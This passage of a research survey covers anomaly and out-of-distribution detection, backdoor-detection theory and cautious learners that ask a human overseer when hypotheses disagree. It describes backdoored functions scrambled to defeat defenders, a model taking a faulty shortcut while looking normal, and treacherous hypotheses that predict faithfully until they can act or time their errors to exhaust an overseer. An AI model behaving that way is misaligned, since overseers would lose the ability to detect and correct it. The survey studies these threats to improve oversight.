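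The husky on grass belongs with those altered images because its label is in D and only the background is new. Ideally, a network would name the breed correctly without flagging the image, and training it to doubt unfamiliar-looking pictures makes that less likely. Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between generalising and detecting. They also argue that using ordinary classifiers as detectors is misspecified, with no easy fix. Their evidence for this is strongest for unseen classes that resemble the training classes. They report that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, so these scores may still help catch inputs that are obviously out of place.

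### Disagreement among models

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to lack of data or knowledge. To estimate it, developers often train an ensemble, several networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same data, and see whether they disagree. Others approximate a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over all the networks that could explain the data, and draw members from that. In either case they can split the total uncertainty in two:

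H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement,

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term on the right is high when every member is unsure, as with a blurred photograph. The second is high when the members are confident of different answers, which suggests that the training data did not settle the matter.

For the husky on grass, suppose that a network that learned the snow rule gives "husky" a probability of 3 per cent and a network that learned the wolf-like rule gives it 97 per cent. For the yes-or-no question of whether the dog is a husky, the uncertainties in bits are:

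| Ensemble | Average P(husky) | Total | Members' own | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 snow | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 snow, 2 wolf-like | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 99 snow, 1 wolf-like | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The mixed ensemble of five clearly flags the input. The ensemble whose members all learned the snow rule does not, since all five classify the dog as something else. The usual training method doesn't prevent this. The members start with different weights, but they share an architecture, a training algorithm and a D in which every husky stands on snow, so whatever favours the snow rule in one member favours it in the others. If one training run in a hundred learned the wolf-like rule, an ensemble of ten would contain such a member about 10 per cent of the time. In an ensemble of a hundred, one member with a different answer hardly changes the average. A system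 could instead defer to a human whenever any plausible member's answer differs from the rest, but somebody still has to ensure that at least one member has learned the right rule.

Li and colleagues object to the method for a different reason. As training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the members' predictions converge, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero, but unfamiliar inputs do not become rarer. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian output layer to a fixed image network, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the familiar classes. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

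That argument is strongest where the data can determine the model, as they largely can with one output layer on top of fixed features. The two husky rules fit every photograph in D equally well, so an exact Bayesian would keep both, in the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many photographs of snowy huskies were added. With a sensible prior, they would still be uncertain about the meadow case. So the husky failure comes from the narrow range of rules that training produces, and from a prior that favours snow. Replacing the ensemble with a better approximation of the posterior would not help if the network's prior gave the wolf-like rule negligible probability.

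### Whether a model reached its answer in the usual way

Confidence and disagreement both depend on models' outputs, so they can miss cases where a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. In the SmartVault, the predicted videos of a safe diamond and of a hidden theft may match even though the model computes them differently.

In mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano proposed in 2022, developers run the model on trusted cases, record its internal activity, and fit a statistical description of what is normal. They then flag new cases whose activity doesn't fit that description. They don't need to understand the activity or know in advance what form a failure will take.

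The method assumes that the model was right for good reasons on the trusted cases. If the dog network learned to identify huskies by snow, it used snow on every trusted husky. On the photograph from the meadow, it checks for white pixels as before, finds few and names another breed, as it did for other dogs on grass, so there is no unusual mechanism to detect. The same limitation applies to a reporter that learned to simulate a human watching the video, because it does the same thing whether the diamond is safe or stolen. It is better to look for anomalies in the network that predicts the video, since the tampering has to appear somewhere in its computation.

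Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea by fine-tuning two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions in two ways. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other subjects. The training answers were correct when the prompt named Alice or one of 15 similar characters, and followed a faulty shortcut when it named Bob or one of 15 others. The detectors had to recognise when a model was answering in Bob's way.

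The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases were hard questions with 12 different Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A good detector had to tolerate harder questions and new names while flagging a change in method. The researchers tried many scores, some based on internal activations, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and others on how the output would change if parts of the network were altered.

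They also distinguished online from offline detectors. An online detector is given only trusted cases in advance, and developers would need this kind to catch a dangerous answer the first time. An offline detector can also use the unlabeled test cases before scoring them. The best online detector averaged an AUROC of 0.852 across tasks on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. The best offline detector averaged 0.936 and 0.791.

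These averages conceal large differences between tasks. The following figures are means over detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On some other tasks, detection failed on Llama because the model had never learned Bob's behaviour. It had learned the behaviour for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than chance. The population result should be read with some caution, because all the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, so even the normal test cases had shifted in a way the researchers had not intended. However, the detectors did well on Mistral despite the same imbalance.

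It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. In an earlier version of the data, with only one name on each side, they could succeed just by detecting that the prompt did not mention Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added more names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. Even in the new data, the model has to tell the two groups of names apart to behave as trained, so a detector might respond to the names rather than the faulty reasoning. The best detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, nearly as high as on questions where their answers differ. Flagging an answer they share counts as success by the method's standard, but a person who checked it would often find it correct.

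Combining several detectors may add little protection. The results of most activation-based scores were strongly correlated, with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons, so these scores tended to succeed and fail together. Scores based on altering the network were more independent, but simply combining them with the activation-based scores did not improve performance.

The experiment also tested an uncertainty estimate for language models. The researchers repeated each question after adding that "one answer is no" and measured how far the model's answer moved, assuming that a model is easier to sway when it is unsure. On Mistral this had an AUROC of 0.506, so the model was apparently no easier to sway when it used Bob's shortcut than when it reasoned correctly. This was one crude estimate on a small model, and others might do better, but the result fits the general problem that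 a model can be confident while applying a wrong rule.

Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not for high-stakes ones. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of their two models. Both models are far behind current systems, and two are too few to establish a trend.

### Every detector has a prior

Better engineering might eliminate some of these failures, but it would not remove a limit Hubinger identifies on testing where data came from. For any training set and any new point outside it, one can construct a distribution that could have produced the training set and that gives the new point any probability one likes.

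If 1,000 training points could have come from a distribution P, they could also have come from a second distribution that outputs a new point x′ with probability 0.001 and otherwise draws from P. The training set is at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, as likely under the second distribution as under P, so the data hardly favour either. Yet the second distribution would produce x′ about once in 1,000 draws. Raising the probability of x′ to one half would make the training set extremely unlikely but not impossible. Classifying x′ as unfamiliar therefore depends on an assumption, made before seeing any data, that rules out such distributions.

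Every detector has its own prior. Developers who use a confidence score assume that the network will be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, and those who use the Mahalanobis distance assume that familiar inputs form compact clusters in a feature space the network learned for another purpose. Developers who adopt a detector because they distrust a network's inductive bias therefore often rely on that same bias to detect when the network is unreliable.

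Shah replied that Hubinger had restated the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result that no learning method does well on all possible problems. Shah argued that the theorem rarely matters in practice, because a network with a badly wrong prior would perform poorly on held-back data and developers would not release it. This is a good answer for ordinary learning, but it covers only half of what a detector does. Developers can use held-back questions from D to measure how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how often it misses unfamiliar cases, because D contains none. If they collect some unfamiliar cases to test it on, they learn only how well it detects the kinds they thought to collect.

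Learning theory makes the required assumptions precise. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, considers a learner that trains only on familiar cases and is then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Detection counts as learnable if, as the training set grows, the learner's error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection.

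If the collection contains every possible pair of distributions, detection is not learnable. Where the two distributions overlap, the right treatment of an input depends on how often the unfamiliar source produces it, which can't be learned from familiar data. Excluding overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs of a fixed size meet this condition, but so many are possible that the theorem gives little assurance for a training set of realistic size. Fang and colleagues also find realistic conditions under which detection is learnable, including cases where unfamiliar images differ clearly in both subject and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

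*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Even under this definition, OOD detection is not always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many ways of dividing the remaining inputs into familiar and unfamiliar.

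The result changes if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A cautious procedure can then accept a new input only if the training data rule out its being unfamiliar, which means accepting anything within τ of a training example and flagging everything else. This procedure never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. Some learners that ask a human for help include a similar nearest-neighbour test.

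The detector may need a very large number of training examples. If familiar inputs are spread evenly through a ball of diameter 10τ, and each training example covers a ball of radius τ, then by volume alone covering the whole ball in k dimensions takes at least 5ᵏ examples. That is 25 examples in two dimensions and about 95 trillion in 20, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that space, which may be why practical detectors work at all, but then detection again depends on the choice of representation. A gap is also implausible in the husky example, because D already contains grass and dogs with similar shapes.

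Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results under other assumptions, for instance that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the probability density of one or the other varies smoothly. They suggest that detectors may do better in practice than in theory because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties like these. If so, good benchmark results are evidence about new cases only to the extent that those cases share these properties.

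### Detection that is possible but too slow

A detector may also exist in principle and take too long to run. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this using backdoors, hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger. They define a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f.
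2. Chance selects the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on any number of random inputs. The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could choose it, the normal and altered functions could swap roles and no defence would be possible.

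With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This measures how flexible the class is, and equals the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every pattern of yes and no. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs that the change affects, and is never less than one half. So the defender can detect a change reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

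The defender's winning strategy is to relearn the function from a modest number of its outputs. If changed inputs are rare enough, most samples contain none of them, and a function learned from such a sample tends to give the normal answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if the majority answer differs from the original function's answer. If the VC dimension is 100 and one input in a million is changed, the proof allows samples of about 200,000 inputs and an error probability of about 0.15 per cent. If one input in a thousand is changed, the samples can contain only about 200 inputs, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

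The theorem does not cover the husky on grass, because it assumes that the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, and D has no huskies on grass. The strategy would also fail here, because networks trained on the snow network's answers on D would most likely learn to detect snow again and vote with it, as the ensemble did. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if ordinary learning produced a deceptively aligned model, repeating the learning is an unsatisfying defence.

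Defence is harder when the defender has limited time. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender does meaningfully better than guessing for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker can scramble the altered function so thoroughly that the defender learns nothing useful from reading it about where the change is.

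They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction. More plausibly, a trained network would be hard to read in an informal sense. Developers of a real model also have its training data and history, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof, the secret key used to build the altered function would make detection easy, and a model's training history might help in a similar way.

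A defender can work much more quickly for some classes of functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree answers by following yes-or-no branches to a leaf. A random input reaches a particular leaf 30 branches down about once in a billion times, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one random input in a million that deep or deeper. A change that affects almost no inputs must involve a deep leaf in either the original or the altered tree, so the defender can flag inputs that end up unusually deep. This method examines how the function reached its answer, which is also the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection for neural networks.

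Unusual steps are harder to see in other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that a single input triggers. Each gate receives every possible combination of its inputs at least one-eighth of the time, so a defender who checks the gates one at a time finds nothing rare. Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for large neural networks.

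### Choosing what to compare a question with

For a language model, "unfamiliar" should mean unlike the questions in D, whose answers people checked. Those questions are a tiny part of the text a large model is trained on, and few questions are unlike everything in that text. A detector that measures how improbable a question is under the model compares it with all of that text instead of with D.

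Even when a detector makes the right comparison, it can flag answers that are correct. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) introduced 69 distribution shifts to test reward models, which judge which of two responses better follows an instruction. A model trained only on Python programming tasks was right on 84 per cent of questions about US history. Any measure of distance from the checked questions would flag almost all of the history questions, mostly without need.

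Models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on prompts that looked like ordinary instructions. One prompt asks the model to name an animal that barks and not to use capital letters, even though using them would earn $100. The reward models tended to prefer responses that resembled internet text, such as a reply from someone who wanted the money, over those that followed the instruction. On 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, the methods that beat standard fine-tuning were still close to random or worse. These were LLaMA models from 2023, so the scores are dated, but they show that a question's distance from D and the likelihood of a wrong answer can vary independently.

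A shift in checkability alone can leave every score on the input unchanged. In the SmartVault, for example, a reporter that receives only the video may get the same input whether the diamond is safe or stolen. If D contains only scenes where the diamond is safe and D′ contains thefts with identical videos, any score computed from the video has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

In the other case, the input contains the relevant information but is too hard to interpret. Friedl and colleagues' model labels code based on the verdicts of an engineer who cannot see subtle flaws. Sound programs and subtly flawed ones do not overlap, but they may differ by a single character, so there may be no gap of the kind that Garov and Chaudhuri require. Reliably detecting the flawed programs would require solving the problem that the engineer could not. The labelling model's internal activity may still help if it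 reflects the flaw even though the model's label does not, which is the situation that mechanistic anomaly detection was designed for.

Li and colleagues complain that a model of D alone cannot supply the ratio of a question's probabilities under D and D′. Developers who already have the questions in D′ can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. This may work well, but it only identifies which set a question came from, which the developers already knew. If D′ consists entirely of long-range forecasts and D of short-range ones, the classifier flags all of D′, including the forecasts that the system would have got right. Finding the wrong answers within D′ requires a score for error, and nobody has the true answers needed to fit or test such a score.

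None of these input scores depends on who will receive the flagged question, so the husky in the meadow gets the same score whether or not the overseer knows dog breeds.

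## Learners that ask a human when plausible hypotheses disagree

Averaging a large ensemble can hide disagreement from a single member, so a learner could instead ask the overseer whenever any plausible hypothesis disagrees with the rest. Its developers would have to decide which hypotheses count as plausible, and would want to know how often it will ask. Two groups of theorists have designed cautious learners and proved limits on how much harm they do and how many questions they ask. One design relies on a prior over hypotheses about the overseer, and the other on a measure of how similar two situations are.

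### The lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that imitates an overseer while it works. At every step it either chooses an action itself or asks the overseer to choose one. Each of its hypotheses gives the probability that the overseer would take each action after any possible history of events. Giving a label counts as an action, so the two husky rules can serve as hypotheses about how an overseer labels photographs.

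Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so mistakes have no lasting effects. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. Their example is a sales representative at a software company, who cannot restart a relationship with a client after a mistake. In their setting, both the environment and the overseer's behaviour may depend on everything that has happened so far.

The learner begins with a list of hypotheses, which may be infinite, and a prior weight for each. The list could hold every program that computes such probabilities within a time limit, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. Each step then runs as follows:

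1. The learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the steps at which the overseer chose the action.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on, and keeps hypothesis n if wₙ ≥ α · (w₁ + … + wₙ). The number α, which developers choose, sets how small a weight still counts as plausible.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
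4. It picks an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability, θ, it asks the overseer and carries out the overseer's choice.

Suppose the snow rule starts with 99.9 per cent of the weight and the wolf-like rule with 0.1 per cent. Both fit D equally well, so training on D doesn't change the weights. On a photograph of a husky in a meadow, the snow rule gives "husky" a probability of 3 per cent and the wolf-like rule gives it 97 per cent. If α is 0.01, the learner drops the wolf-like rule and mislabels the photograph 97 per cent of the time. If α is 0.0001, it keeps both rules. The lowest probability either rule gives is then 3 per cent for both "husky" and "not a husky", so the learner asks a human the remaining 94 per cent of the time.

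Each time an overseer who knows dogs answers "husky", the odds in favour of the wolf-like rule are multiplied by about 32. After five such answers the snow rule has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight, so the learner drops it and stops asking about huskies on grass.

The safety comes from the minimum, which makes the learner underestimate how likely the overseer is to take each action. Suppose the true hypothesis about the overseer is among those kept, and the overseer would take some action with probability q. The learner chooses that action by itself with probability at most q, and asking adds θq, so the total is at most (1 + θ)q. If the overseer would never take the action, q is 0 and the learner never takes it.

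### What Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |A| the number of available actions. Theorem 1 limits how much the learner asks over its whole life:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and E stands for the expected value. The right-hand side is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. But the theorem limits a sum of cubes, and the number of queries can still be infinite. A learner that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would have a sum of cubes of only about 2.6, yet it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop altogether.

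Theorem 2 concerns the condition on which safety depends, that the true hypothesis stays among those kept:

P(the learner keeps the true hypothesis at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

The learner can drop the truth only if the truth's weight falls below α, so that the weight's reciprocal rises above 1/α. The reciprocal starts at 1/w and never increases in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

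Under the two theorems, a smaller α makes the learner less likely to drop the truth but raises the limit on asking, which grows with the cube of 1/α. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, the prior weight of the truth. The limit then grows with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w multiplies the limit by 16. They call this a weakness and do not know whether a better bound exists. Developers also have to estimate w without knowing which hypothesis is true, and the paper gives no general advice on how to do so.

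Theorem 5 turns these results into a statement about harm. Let B be some bad event within the first t steps, let p be its probability if the overseer had acted throughout, and let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. The probability that B happens under the learner while it still keeps the true hypothesis is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, though very slowly. Something the overseer would almost never have let happen is therefore also unlikely under the learner. Theorem 5 requires a "fair" setting, in which an action has the same effect whether the learner or the overseer chose it.

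Earlier guarantees capped how bad any single outcome could be. Cohen and colleagues argue that this ignores why some events are rare. People tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a bad event, but they keep the chance of a devastating one well below one in a hundred. An event that a careful person makes almost impossible may therefore be arbitrarily bad.

### The travel-agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the learner in a simulated travel agency with three clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the overseer sends the restaurant team four yes-or-no instructions, on whether it should have vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialities and be photogenic. For each client and each feature, the overseer says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. These 12 probabilities, with three possible values each, give 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits if the record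 of recommendations fits some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the correct set.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the learner ran for 32,768 steps with each of 20 random seeds. It asked the overseer 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant at about three steps in eight, so in each run the learner handled roughly 96 per cent of about 12,300 requests without help.

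The paper shows what the learner had inferred about the second client by step 1,000 of one run. For the pattern no, yes, no, yes, the best-supported hypothesis gave a probability of 0.222. The learner used 0.111, the lowest figure from any hypothesis it kept, although that hypothesis had only about one four-millionth of the weight of the best-supported one. Calculated from the weights in the paper, the lowest probabilities for all sixteen patterns add up to about 0.37, so the learner would still have passed this client's request to the overseer about 63 per cent of the time. This caution also explains why nobody quit over a missing Michelin star. The learner never leaves the star out without asking while it keeps any hypothesis in which the client always wants one.

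The theorems come nowhere near predicting such a good result. If the prior is uniform, the limit in Theorem 1 for this experiment is

17 · 10⁴² · (24 · 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Each θₜ is at most 1, so the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 even if the learner asks every time. The theorem would not rule out constant asking until about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Raising α to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which still keeps the truth with 99 per cent probability, would lower that number only to about 3 × 10³¹. Theorem 5 is even weaker, because at the end of the run its bound is below 1 only for events that the overseer would cause with probability less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

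Theorem 2 shows that the chance that the learner ever drops the true hypothesis in this case is at most about five in a billion.

The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often such a learner might ask than the theorems are, but it was an easy test. The list of hypotheses was built to include the true one. The computer could infer the 12 probabilities separately and so find the exact posterior, and wrong hypotheses soon made wrong predictions. None of them predicted the overseer perfectly for thousands of steps and then failed when an error would do the most harm.

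### How many questions treacherous hypotheses could force

Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). Inner alignment is the problem of keeping a training procedure from selecting a model with its own goals. Some programs that could predict an overseer might be deceptively aligned, predicting faithfully only until they can act. Shah gave the example of a program that simulates an alien civilisation whose members work out that somebody is using their predictions. Participants in the discussion called such hypotheses treacherous or malign.

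Cohen's learner has a defence against treacherous hypotheses. Such a hypothesis does no harm while it predicts correctly. When its prediction differs from the true hypothesis's, the learner asks the overseer, whose answer lowers the treacherous hypothesis's weight. In the comments, Christiano asked how many such questions the learner might ask.

He described a case with N equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses imply that the same catastrophic action is best, and only the true one predicts the catastrophe. On each of the other decisions, a different bad hypothesis predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, and all the rest imply that it is best. The learner sees one hypothesis disagree with all the others every time and cannot tell whether it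 is the true one, so it has to ask on all N decisions.

The number of questions in this case grows as 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Christiano thought that w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴ for a full model of a person, which would require an absurd number of questions. Theorists usually aim for a number that grows with the logarithm of 1/w. A prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would then require on the order of 100 questions instead of 10³⁰.

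Cohen agreed with the conclusion for this case and said that the bound he had proved was worse, but he found the case preposterous as a description of real learning. If the overseer's first action is to write a particular paragraph, at least half of the hypotheses that started with more weight than the truth will have predicted something else, and that observation rules them out. As long as observations keep eliminating hypotheses at this rate, the number of questions stays logarithmic. It would grow faster only once all the remaining hypotheses could predict the overseer well and made only deliberate errors. The relevant quantity would then be the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the truth's, which he expected to be far smaller than 1/w.

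The paper itself makes a similar argument, in which the learner begins by asking consecutive questions. If half of the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight. But if only one hypothesis is wrong at each step, as in Christiano's example, that weight barely increases.

Kosoy, another alignment theorist, replied with a method whose number of questions she could estimate. She simplified the problem to two possible actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that predict with certainty. Her method needs two numbers in advance:

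- δ is a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The learner discards every hypothesis with less weight than δ at the start.
- ε is an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all malign hypotheses.

At each step, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if the other is zero, it takes the favoured action. Otherwise it asks a human and discards every hypothesis that the answer contradicts. Cohen explained that a lead of more than ε is enough because, even if all the malign hypotheses support the favoured action, the others would favour it without them.

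At first the two totals are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, so each answer removes about half of the remaining weight. It takes about log(1/ε) questions to bring that weight down to around ε. From then on, each answer removes at least one hypothesis, and since every survivor has a weight of at least δ, at most about ε/δ of them are left. The total is

O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ).

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, this comes to about 10 questions in the first stage and 1,000 in the second, compared with a million in Christiano's example. In that example, nearly all the weight is malign, so ε is close to 1 and ε/δ is about N, as he said.

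The sketch also assumes that any predictor using only the non-malign part of the prior is safe, and that asking a human never makes safe behaviour unsafe. Kosoy said both assumptions needed more scrutiny. She had earlier pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for deterministic overseers, and guessed that overseers who act partly at random would raise the second term to ε²/δ². His main doubt was whether ε/δ is small enough to be manageable. If programs that model a person are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended one took 100 more bits to specify than an effective treacherous one. A prior that halves with each bit would then make ε/δ about 2¹⁰⁰, and a learner asking a billion questions a second would need about 40 trillion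 years. He assigned a significant probability to a ratio at least that large. He also thought that efficient learning algorithms probably run a single hypothesis most of the time, so running ε/δ of them could multiply the computation needed for every prediction. He doubted that it is always safe to wait for an answer, since many systems could end up waiting at once.

The participants gave several reasons for thinking the ratio large or small:

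- Cohen's own best guess was that the treacherous program is the longer one, because it has to work out what the overseer would do and also decide when to deviate. Christiano answered that part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. He added that if Cohen were right, nobody would need a cautious learner, because choosing the simplest hypothesis would be enough.
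- Cohen expected many treacherous hypotheses to err at the same moments, because some moments offer more influence than others, and one question then exposes them all. Spreading their errors out would wear down the overseer, but no single hypothesis would gain from doing its share. Christiano replied that a moment when the learner is almost sure to ask is a poor one to choose. If there are a billion capable treacherous hypotheses and people will answer only a billion questions, he argued, they should expect to lose at least as much as the billionth-best opportunity would yield.
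- Kosoy proposed changing the prior so that it no longer favours programs that simulate other worlds, and thought most remaining flaws would affect ε and δ about equally. Christiano found this approach frightening, because any gap between the written prior and the right one might be open to exploitation.

Christiano brought up the ratio of treacherous to true weight in his first comment, and Kosoy sketched an estimate of how the number of questions would depend on it. Nobody in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* could measure this ratio, and their estimates rested on intuitions about programs that nobody has written. Cohen's argument for a logarithmic start is convincing, but Christiano is right that it isn't part of any theorem. It also covers the early stage, when wrong hypotheses are easy to find, while the dispute is mostly about the later stage.

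Christiano also asked how many questions a learner would need to ask to keep its probability of causing a catastrophe within a small margin of the overseer's. He expected that halving the margin would at least double the number of questions. Cohen thought such a guarantee was achievable but had not proved one.

### Asking when the nearest example is too far away

Tracking every plausible hypothesis usually takes too much computation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid this computation by having the learner ask for help when an input is too far from those the overseer has already handled.

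At each step their learner receives an input, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks an overseer, called a mentor. Each action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs over all T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never observes payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

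Plaut and colleagues want the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the number of questions grows more slowly than T, so that the learner asks at an ever smaller share of steps. They first prove that this is impossible in general, because the worst-case regret of any learner that asks so rarely approaches 1. In the worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

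Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and knowing which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 32,000 sections, the learner asks no questions in at least 97 per cent of the sections. In those it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. If risk can change at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, a wrong guess carries an average risk of about 1 in 126,000. Over some 484,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 2 per cent.

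The result holds even if the learner knows all the inputs in advance. The proof uses more sections than questions but fewer than steps, because with far more sections, each mistake would do too little damage for the total to become large.

Plaut and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy, the rule the mentor uses to choose actions, belongs to a known class that is not too flexible. A finite VC dimension is enough if no small region of inputs can be much more likely than it would be under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class must meet the stricter condition of having a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. For example, rules of the form "act if the reading is above some cut-off" have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

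They also assume what they call local generalization. For any two inputs x and x′,

|payoff(x, mentor's action at x) − payoff(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where L is some constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. In words, what the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do in this one. Their positive result also covers payoffs that vary from step to step, as long as they meet this condition.

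The learner starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them equal weights. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action it recommends.
3. Among the inputs it has stored, it finds the nearest one at which the mentor took that same action. If this is further away than a set distance r, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
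4. If the stored input is close enough, it takes the recommended action.

The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance test limits the harm from each one. When the learner acts alone, the mentor has taken the same action in a situation at most r away, so by local generalization the action is at most L · r less safe than the mentor's choice. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it can treat a stored example as relevant only if the mentor took the action the policy now recommends.

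With suitable settings the regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors for the complexity of the class and the spread of the inputs. For a million steps, these expressions give:

| Numbers describing an input (n) | Questions | Regret | Steps before the learner asks at 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 10¹² |
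| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 10⁸⁴ |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 | 10⁸⁰⁴ |

These are upper limits, and a real learner might do much better. But with 100 numbers per input, a learner could ask at nearly every step, be far less safe than the mentor, and still satisfy the guarantee. The learner needs stored examples throughout the space of inputs, and the number required grows exponentially with n, as it does for the nearest-neighbour detector. The theorem is therefore informative only if a few numbers can capture everything that matters about an input.

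### When actions change what happens next

In the 2024 model, Plaut and colleagues compare the learner and mentor on the same sequence of inputs, which doesn't fully penalise a learner for steering into a bad situation it cannot recover from. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where each action affects the next state, some changes are permanent and the learner also has to earn reward.

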